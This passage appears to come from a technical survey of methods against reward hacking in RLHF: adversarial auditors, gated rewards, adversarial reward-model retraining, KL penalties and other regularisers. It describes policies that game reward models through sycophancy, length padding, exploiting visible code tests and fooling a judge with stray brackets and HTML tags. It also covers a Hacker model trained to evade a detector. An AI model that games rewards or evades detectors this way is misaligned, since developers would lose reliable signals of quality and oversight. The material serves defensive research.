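Both sets of examples use prompts from the same distribution, so the Auditor can't separate them by topic. It might separate them by author, since the genuine examples come from a dataset and the exploits come from one language model. At the start the Hacker is an ordinary model, and many of its responses are not exploits. An Auditor that learned to recognise the Hacker's style would do well on these examples, but it would also give low scores to good responses from the policy, which starts from the same model.

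Training can fail if either model improves too fast. An Auditor that rejects everything gives the Hacker little guidance about what to try next, and one that accepts everything gives it no incentive to find less obvious exploits. For the first 200 steps, Beigi and colleagues update the Auditor once for every five updates of the Hacker. After that, they update the Auditor only when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses exceeds 0.5. They also train the Hacker against a moving average of the Auditor's weights, which keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update. If the Auditor changes abruptly, the average takes about 140 updates to move halfway to the new weights.

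### The gated reward

When the contest is over, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severely the gate reduces rewards. In a test from the first version, Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards. The Auditor's average output was 0.82 for the genuine responses and 0.19 for the exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response scored 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward and one scored 0.19 keeps 4%. With $\gamma = 3$, they keep 55% and less than 1%. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, separated the groups less well. Its averages differed by 0.44, compared with 0.63 for the Auditor.

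The researchers tried values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 8. Task performance was best at $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and length, and at $\gamma = 3$ for code gaming (exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the programming problem). Choosing $\gamma$ this way again requires a measure of true quality.

The gate is closely related to a feature penalty, since

$$R\,A^{\gamma} = R - R\,(1 - A^{\gamma})$$

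This penalises the feature $1 - A^{\gamma}$ with a strength $\lambda$ equal to the response's reward. A high-scoring exploit therefore loses more than a low-scoring one, which is sensible because training would otherwise favour it more. But false alarms also take the most reward from excellent answers. At $A = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, an answer that scores 4 loses three points and ends up with the same reward as an unflagged answer that scores 1.

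The Auditor is frozen while the policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is safe because the Auditor has already faced the Hacker, which was under stronger pressure to exploit the reward, and that updating the Auditor would destabilise training. Their KL penalties weaken the first argument, because the coefficient is 0.1 for the Hacker and 0.05 for the policy. The policy may therefore move further from the reference policy than the Hacker did and produce responses that the Auditor never saw.

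### Why the reward's zero point matters

The gate can raise the score of a response that both the reward model and the Auditor rated poorly, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between zero and one brings it closer to zero. If the reward model gives a response −2 and the Auditor gives it $A = 0.2$, then with $\gamma = 2$ the gated reward is $-2 \times 0.04 = -0.08$.

The problem isn't confined to bad responses. Adding a constant $c$ to every score is normally harmless, but with a gate it is not:

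$$(R + c)\,A^{\gamma} = R\,A^{\gamma} + c\,A^{\gamma}$$

The constant sets the strength of a separate bonus for satisfying the Auditor, or of a penalty if the constant is negative. Suppose a good answer scores 1 with $A = 0.9$, and an exploit scores 3 with $A = 0.3$. The table shows their rewards with $\gamma = 2$ after adding different constants to both scores.

| Constant added | Good answer, before → after gate | Exploit, before → after gate |
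|---|---|---|
| +4 | 5 → 4.05 | 7 → 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 → 0.81 | 3 → 0.27 |
| −4 | −3 → −2.43 | −1 → −0.09 |

The reward model and the Auditor make the same distinctions in every row, but in the last row the policy learns to produce the exploit. The order reverses at any constant below −0.75.

Negative scores are common. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave random text an average score of −3.42 and GPT-5's answers an average of 17.48. Some developers also shift the scores so that their mean is zero, which usually makes many of them negative. Beigi and colleagues do not state how they normalise rewards. The responses in their detection test had average rewards of about 0.9, which would fit a scale from 0 to 1. This problem cannot arise on such a scale.

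A developer can avoid the problem by mapping rewards to a positive range before applying the gate, for example with the sigmoid function, but the range still determines how strong the gate is. Subtracting $\lambda(1-A)$ works at any zero point because the penalty doesn't depend on $R$. With GRPO, the developer can also give every response that fails an audit the lowest possible reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) notes that such a response can never have a positive advantage, whatever the rest of its group scores.

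### Results and the KL baseline

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its responses were, and how often it exploited the visible tests in programming problems.

| | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Adversarial Reward Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length, tokens | 341 | 261 | 157 |
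| Code gaming | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |

The average length before training was 142 tokens, so the method prevented most of the growth. It also gave a slightly higher ROUGE-L score than plain PPO (25.0 compared with 24.1), so the shorter summaries were no worse by that measure. The first version used Llama-2-7B, and the differences were similar. In that version, sycophancy ended close to its level before training (38.4% compared with 36.2%), but code gaming was more than four times as common as before training (19.6% compared with 4.2%).

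These differences are large, but the comparison with the KL penalty is hard to interpret. The researchers give $\beta = 0.05$ for their own method but no value for the PPO baseline with a KL penalty, and they don't describe tuning it. A stronger penalty would probably have reduced all three kinds of hacking further, though it might also have lowered quality. The baseline represents only one penalty strength, and other strengths could give results closer to the new method's.

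The gate also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Multiplying every reward by 0.67, the share that a typical genuine response keeps at $\gamma = 2$, has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to about 0.075. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from the smaller rewards, which keep the policy closer to the reference whether or not the Auditor identifies the right responses.

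The first version's transfer experiments make this more plausible. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on one kind of hacking and used it to gate the reward for another. The table gives the resulting hacking rate or length, with the Auditor's AUC for detecting that kind of hacking in brackets.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor, PPO | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
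| No Auditor, PPO with KL | 58.3% | 268 | 48.5% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% (0.82) | 178 (0.77) | 48.2% (0.58) |
| Length | 42.1% (0.75) | 162 (0.79) | 51.6% (0.55) |
| Code gaming | 54.8% (0.62) | 246 (0.59) | 19.6% (0.84) |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Auditors trained on sycophancy also detect length exploits well, and vice versa. The reward model's activations for these two exploits largely overlap, while those for code gaming form a separate cluster. An Auditor trained on all three does almost as well as the specialised ones, so a developer who expects several kinds of hacking doesn't need a separate Auditor for each.

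An Auditor trained on sycophancy barely beats guessing at detecting code gaming, with an AUC of 0.58, yet it lowered code gaming by 13 points, about as much as the KL penalty did. It seems unlikely that such a poor detector did this by picking out the right responses. Smaller rewards would explain the drop, although the Auditor may also have caught a few very common exploits. A control that multiplied every reward by the gate's average value would distinguish these explanations. Detection clearly contributes too, since the Auditor trained on code gaming lowered it by 42 points.

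Even the best Auditors make many mistakes. An AUC of 0.82 means that an Auditor gives a random genuine response a higher output than a random exploit 82% of the time. If the outputs for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, the threshold that balances the two kinds of error would misclassify about 26% of each group. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates, but those rates and the AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 can't both describe the same test set. It is therefore unclear how often the gate mistakenly lowers a good answer's reward.

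Hacking itself also transferred. Training a model only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. If this holds more widely, correcting one exploit may reduce others, and ignoring an exploit in code may lead to worse behaviour in conversation.

No independent group appears to have replicated any of these results as of October 2026.

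### How much the opponent adds

The ideal test of whether training against the Hacker improves the Auditor would compare the Auditor with an identical detector trained on exploits from a policy that ignores the detector. The closest published comparison varies $\lambda_A$, the weight on passing the Auditor in the Hacker's reward.

| $\lambda_A$ | Auditor's average AUC | Sycophancy | Length, tokens | Code gaming | Programming problems solved |
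|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 43.0% | 190 | 29.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 34.9% | 151 | 17.5% | 35.8% |

The method achieves between 71% and 82% of its full improvement over PPO even when the Hacker has little incentive to pass the Auditor. A stronger incentive produces the rest of the improvement and makes the most difference for code gaming. Raising the weight to 1.0 reduces hacking slightly further, but the policy solves fewer programming problems and its helpfulness score falls from 78.6 to 73.9.

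The Hacker also needs a different reward from the policy's. When the researchers trained the Hacker on the gated reward, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the final rate of hacking rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. Good answers also get a high gated reward, so the Hacker can score well without finding exploits.

The measures that stabilise adversarial training have moderate effects. Removing the warm-up period raised code gaming from 18.4% to 25.5%, and shrinking the buffer to 250 examples raised it to 25.0%. The Auditor's design matters about as much or more. Without the contrastive loss, average AUC fell to 0.76 and code gaming rose to 26.2%. The weakest variant had an average AUC of 0.70 and a code gaming rate of 42.6%, close to the 43.7% for PPO with a KL penalty. A developer should measure the detector's accuracy before using it as a gate, because a mediocre detector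 may be little better than a KL penalty.

Larger Auditors helped only up to a point. An Auditor needed about 25 million parameters to detect length exploits, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

### Retraining the reward model on its failures

A gate is meant to suppress the effects of the reward model's errors without correcting them. If a search can find examples of those errors, the developer can also add the examples to the preference data and train a better reward model.

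Adv-RM, proposed by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, finds such examples by looking for disagreement between two reward models. It trains a policy to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and the other model $R_2$ scores low:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

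The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that responses below the threshold always get less reward than those above it. The researchers set $\lambda$ to around 10, because with equal weights the policy might find good responses that both models score highly, but one scores higher than the other. In a test where a third reward model served as the true reward, equal weights cut the search's success rate from 93% to 16%.

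People compared ordinary responses with those the search found for three leading reward models. A pair counted as a success if the reward model preferred the new response and people preferred the ordinary one. The success rates were 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. When ordinary training was continued for far too long, the rates were only 18% to 24%, so a policy that looks for failures finds many more of them. A language model judge can miss these failures. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

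The researchers then add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each with an above-average ordinary response as the winner and a discovered failure as the loser. They train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search against it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

Disagreement between reward models indicates low quality only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the stand-in for true reward was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses the search produced. A developer can therefore use disagreement to find failures, but subtracting it from the reward during ordinary training would mostly add noise.

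With the retrained reward model, the policy continued to improve on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. Its best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that training can run longer before reward hacking begins. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%).

Conventional RLHF took 224 GPU-hours in these experiments, and two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the discovered failures resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The search also misses any error that both reward models share. Zhang and colleagues found that searches limited to readable text miss some failures.

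The Auditor and Adv-RM both look for responses that score too high. Reward models also score some good responses too low, as Fein and colleagues found with long correct answers to maths questions. REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for both kinds of error without a second reward model or a list of suspected features.

REFORM starts with two language models, one trained on the preference data and the other on the same data with the labels reversed. The first writes responses that people should prefer. For each token, the method takes the five most probable options and favours the one that gives the partial response the lowest reward, which should produce a good response with a low reward. With the reversed model, it favours the token that gives the highest reward, which produces bad responses with high rewards. Limiting the choice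 to five tokens keeps the text readable, although allowing more uncovered additional failures among the bad responses.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to have the most influence on the reward model. They keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other response in the original pair, then add the corrected pairs to the data and retrain from scratch. The training sets grew by 10%, the maximum possible with two new responses per selected pair.

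The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average across tests that added unnecessary length, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, although they did slightly worse on capital letters. A method that pairs responses with prompts they were not written for was less robust on average and used about eight times the original data. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these losses amount to about three and nine pairs and may be noise. Policies trained with the new reward model on BeaverTails gave slightly less harmful responses.

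The reward model had to be retrained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang only fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Adding a term that kept its activations close to their old values raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

Both methods label the new pairs automatically. Adv-RM's labels depend on the assumption that a response is bad if the second reward model rates it far below the first, and REFORM's depend on the assumption that each language model's responses keep the quality it was trained to produce. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to label the discovered pairs, which would be affordable for the thousand or so that Adv-RM adds. This seems worthwhile, because a wrong label trains the new reward model to make an error that the old one may not have made.

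### Choosing between a penalty, a gate and retraining

If the developer can name the feature, measure it with little compute and show that it doesn't improve responses, a fixed penalty is usually the best place to start. Length and stock phrases are the clearest cases. The penalty takes almost no compute, whereas an adversarial search would take hundreds of GPU-hours to find the same feature. The penalty is also easy to remove, and a developer can see exactly how much it subtracts from each response's reward.

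A gate makes more sense for behaviour that is easy to recognise in examples but hard to reduce to one feature, such as code gaming. To use one, the developer needs reliable examples of good and bad responses, rewards with a sensible zero point, and an Auditor that is accurate on the policy's own responses. A gate also works when the developer can read the reward model's activations but can't retrain it as described here because they lack its original preference data.

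Retraining is the better choice when several projects share the reward model, because every later use benefits from the correction. It is also the most direct way to raise the scores of good responses that are rated too low. A gate on positive rewards can't do this because it can only lower scores.

The developer needs to check a frozen gate or penalty as training goes on. They can periodically have people judge responses from the current policy, including ones that the detector accepted. If the detector has become less accurate, the developer can pause training to run the search again from the current policy and update the detector. This keeps the reward stable between updates and avoids relying on one detector throughout training. Any Auditor or probe that reads the reward model's activations also needs retraining whenever the reward model changes.

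## How feature penalties compare with KL penalties and other regularisers

A feature penalty changes which responses earn the most reward, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whatever causes the movement. Most RLHF runs already include a KL penalty, so developers need to know what a feature penalty adds. They can also use newer regularisers, which restrain training in other ways and, like the KL penalty, don't require them to identify the spurious feature.

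The difference is easiest to see when $\beta$ is large and the policy moves only a little. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the average of any feature $\phi$ then changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\phi, R \mid x)$$

where the covariance is across the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The true reward follows the same rule, with $R^{*}$ in place of $\phi$. Raising $\beta$ therefore slows the growth of length and the improvement in quality by the same factor. A feature penalty changes the covariance itself, to $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, R) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, and a suitable $\lambda$ brings it to zero.

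### A feature penalty as a change of reference

The two penalties are more closely related than they look. Writing the KL divergence as an average log ratio puts both of them inside one expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \lambda\phi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\lambda\phi}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

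Now define a second reference policy, which produces the feature less often than the original one:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The inner bracket equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\lambda}) - \log Z(x)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \lambda\phi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\lambda}) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

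The last term depends only on the prompt, so it has no effect on training. Subtracting a feature penalty is therefore the same as keeping the original reward and measuring the KL penalty from $\pi_{\lambda}$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The equality holds for every policy, not just the optimal one.

In the earlier four-response example, with $\lambda = \beta = 0.5$, the new reference gives 84% of its probability to D, the one-line reply, and 15% to A, the best answer. The padded responses B and C share the remaining half a per cent. The original reward, which includes a bonus for length, then raises A's probability to 69%, the same as under the penalised reward.

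Because the new reference depends on $\lambda/\beta$, a developer who changes $\beta$ might think of changing $\lambda$ in proportion. That would be a mistake if the aim is to cancel a bias in the reward. Suppose that $R = R^{*} + b\phi$. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R^{*} + (b-\lambda)\phi}{\beta}\right)$$

and $\lambda = b$ removes the bias at every $\beta$. What $\beta$ does change is the cost of getting $\lambda$ wrong. If $\lambda$ is too small by 0.25 points per unit of length, each extra unit multiplies a response's odds by 1.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 12 at $\beta = 0.1$.

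Correcting the reward also changes which $\beta$ is best. With $\lambda = 0.5$, expected quality in the example rises from 0.67 at $\beta = 2$ to 0.82 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.93 at $\beta = 0.25$. Without the feature penalty, it falls from 0.62 to 0.50 and 0.46 over the same values of $\beta$. It therefore makes sense to estimate $\lambda$ first and then search for $\beta$ with the feature penalty in place, because keeping the $\beta$ that suited the uncorrected reward would lose much of the benefit.

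### When each penalty helps

The table shows what a KL penalty can do on its own in the same example. Each row gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 | <0.01 | 0.50 |
| β = 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| β = 3 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
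| β = 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

A stronger KL penalty undoes the damage but leaves quality barely above the reference policy's, because the covariances make quality rise by about $0.09/\beta$ and length by about $2.2/\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. No choice of $\beta$ improves that ratio.

The policy in the last row is better because the feature penalty makes it move in a better direction, not because it stays closer to the reference. Its KL divergence is 0.20, and a policy trained without the feature penalty at $\beta \approx 1.5$ moves equally far but reaches an expected quality of only 0.61.

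The KL penalty does better than the feature penalty when the developer penalises the wrong feature. Suppose the rewards are the same but the bias is towards a confident tone, which nobody has measured, and the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 0 describe tone instead of length. The developer suspects length and penalises that. If all four responses are equally long, the penalty has no effect. If A is the longest because it explains its reasoning, the penalty lowers expected quality. With lengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, expected quality at $\beta = 0.5$ falls from 0.50 to 0.44. The KL penalty still gives 0.63 at $\beta = 3$, since it doesn't depend on what caused the error.

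KL penalties are much more effective against exploits that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose one in 1,000 of its responses contains an exploit, and the reward model scores that response five points above all the others. At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy produces the exploit 96% of the time, but at $\beta = 2$ only 1.2% of the time. Padding is harder to suppress with a KL penalty because ordinary language models already pad, so more padding adds little KL divergence.

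Even a rare exploit can outweigh the KL penalty if its reward is high enough. With a reward lead of 50 points instead of five, the policy would again produce it 96% of the time at $\beta = 5$. How well a KL penalty works therefore depends partly on how extreme the reward model's errors can be.

### The evidence on KL penalties

Asking people to judge responses throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a stronger reward model, called the gold model, instead. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller proxy reward model, then scores the policy trained on that proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this setup in a 2023 study that much of the later work builds on. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports that in that study, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy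 moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

This pattern is a reason to limit drift, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty is a good way to do so. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study to support the claim that the penalty slows training and may not improve the final result.

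Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask how extreme the errors in a reward must be before a KL penalty stops helping. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, which can have a light or heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no better true quality than that policy.

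For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. A policy can raise the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. This adds about 20 points to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Rarer, larger errors can give it the same 20 points at an even smaller divergence. If the tail were instead exponential, $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of an error above 10,000 to one in 1,000 would add only about 10 points and produce a divergence of about 10.

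Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of true quality, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit. But they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. A bias towards length, for example, usually isn't independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two real reward models to see whether their tails were light or heavy. The scores that Starling-7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores for random tokens did not clearly show either kind of tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average response, but the chat model was so unlikely to produce it that using it in 1% of responses would create a KL divergence of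 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02. This is modest evidence that a KL penalty protects against extreme scores in models like these. The researchers measured the tail of the reward rather than of its error, and they tested reward models that developers no longer consider strong.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee based on another divergence. According to Kwa and colleagues, they showed that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed limiting changes in the states that the policy visits. When each response gets a single score, a guarantee of this general kind takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\rho > 0$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy then equals $\rho R^{*}$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated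 with $R^{*}$. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

limits how much the policy can gain from that remainder, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R^{*}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

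In the four-response example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.25. The bound guarantees an expected quality of at least 0.62 for the policy at $\beta = 3$, slightly above the reference policy's, but only 0.35 for the policy at $\beta = 0.5$. A developer could estimate $\rho$ by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's responses, without knowing which features cause the errors. But with a correlation this low, the bound lets the policy move very little from the reference policy.

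Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples for tasks with rule-based rewards, and a report on Kimi as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. Their own experiments suggest why the choice depends on the reward. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. In one version, an automatic checker rewarded correct answers and a required format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the right answer, judged correctness instead.

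| Accuracy (%) | Checker, 0.5B policy | Checker, 1.5B policy | Model judge, 0.5B policy | Model judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regulariser | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model was useful only when trained with the penalty. Without a regulariser, policies learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and HTML tags, which few developers would have thought to penalise in advance.

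### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward rules out heavy tails altogether. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, they score up to ten responses from the reference policy and replace the reward with

$$R_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y^{m}_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

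Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the response beats a typical reference response. It rises fastest when the two responses are about equally good, and levels off near 1. A response that already wins 99% of the time can gain at most another 0.01, however high its raw score rises.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data, then used another language model to compare its AlpacaEval responses with those of the starting model. The win rates below are statistically adjusted for response length.

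| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 899 |
| Unchanged reward | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| ODIN, with a separate head for length | 0.0 | 3,672 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
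| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

ODIN's failure is the most relevant result for feature penalties. Its quality head is meant not to reward length, yet the policy's responses became four times as long and lost every comparison. Either the quality head rewarded some other feature that led to longer responses, or training broke down for unrelated reasons. Clipping also failed. Its limits follow the running mean, so they can rise with the policy's scores.

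The comparison probably overstates what PAR adds to a well-tuned KL penalty. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.005 in these experiments. When Fu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate run with the unchanged reward, the proxy reward fell and the win rate improved. PAR also strengthens any KL penalty used with it. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so differences between rewards shrink to at most a quarter of their size, which has the same effect as making $\beta$ at least four times as large.

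PAR never changes which of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward, so it doesn't remove a bias. In the four-response example, it raises expected quality at $\beta = 0.5$ from 0.50 to 0.62, about as much as a stronger KL penalty does, but B still has the highest reward. Responses still grew by a third in the experiment.

PAR's main benefit is keeping training stable for longer. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make that harder. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, and little difference for Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse with the ordinary reward either. Fu and colleagues found only a small improvement in the best checkpoint, so a developer who stops training at the right time gains little from PAR, though PAR makes it much easier to do so.

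### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues restrain training by penalising steepness instead of distance. If $J(\theta)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, their method maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

The second term is large when a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. The researchers argue that exploits often lie on such narrow peaks. If the true reward varies smoothly between similar responses, then a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Their proof assumes a policy with continuous, normally distributed outputs, which language models don't have, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

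One experiment supports the proposed mechanism. During training on summaries, the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses shrank at the same time. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers.

| Win rate (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
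| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regulariser | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

This is a fairer test of the KL penalty than the single baseline of Beigi and colleagues, because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of every method at each model size. Its weakness is that GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preference labels for the reward model and decided the win rates, so if it favours long or confident answers, the test counts that bias as quality.

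Gradient regularisation adds little computing time. In one set-up, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds. It can also keep a policy from concentrating on the easy part of a reward. In the maths experiment with the checker, the unregularised policy learned to prioritise the required format over correct answers. The regularised policy followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. A developer could have lowered the weight on format directly, but only after noticing the problem.

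The method is less promising against a bias like length, because a bonus that grows steadily with every token creates a long, gentle slope rather than a narrow peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong, and where the small gradient would give a false sense of security.

Reference resets need less new code. The developer keeps the ordinary KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. On the summarising task, with a gold model as judge, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and that of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%. The win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changed (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

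Resets gave better results than the researchers could get by lowering $\beta$, although in theory resets shouldn't help. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's weight by $e^{R/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds produce the same policy as training once with $\beta/i$. In the four-response example, six rounds at $\beta = 3$ would lower expected quality from 0.63 after the first round to 0.50. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the path that training takes, since late in each round the policy settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. This explanation fits their measurements, but a developer who relies on it has no fixed limit on how far the policy drifts.

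### Staying within the reward model's training data

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy, yet what matters is whether the reward model can judge a response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, target this directly. They train the reward model to predict the next token of its own training data as well as to score responses. During reinforcement learning they call a token supported if this predictor, $b$, gives it a positive probability. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text after adding it and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The method then estimates the value of each token as

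$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. An unsupported token therefore looks as bad as any token can, and a policy that uses only supported tokens keeps its ordinary values.

To check that support is a useful signal, Dai and colleagues compared the proxy's choices with those of a gold model. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they didn't. With proxies of three sizes, the method reached a higher gold reward than every other method tested, including KL penalties of several strengths. It also kept improving the policy at KL divergences where the KL-penalised policies had begun to get worse.

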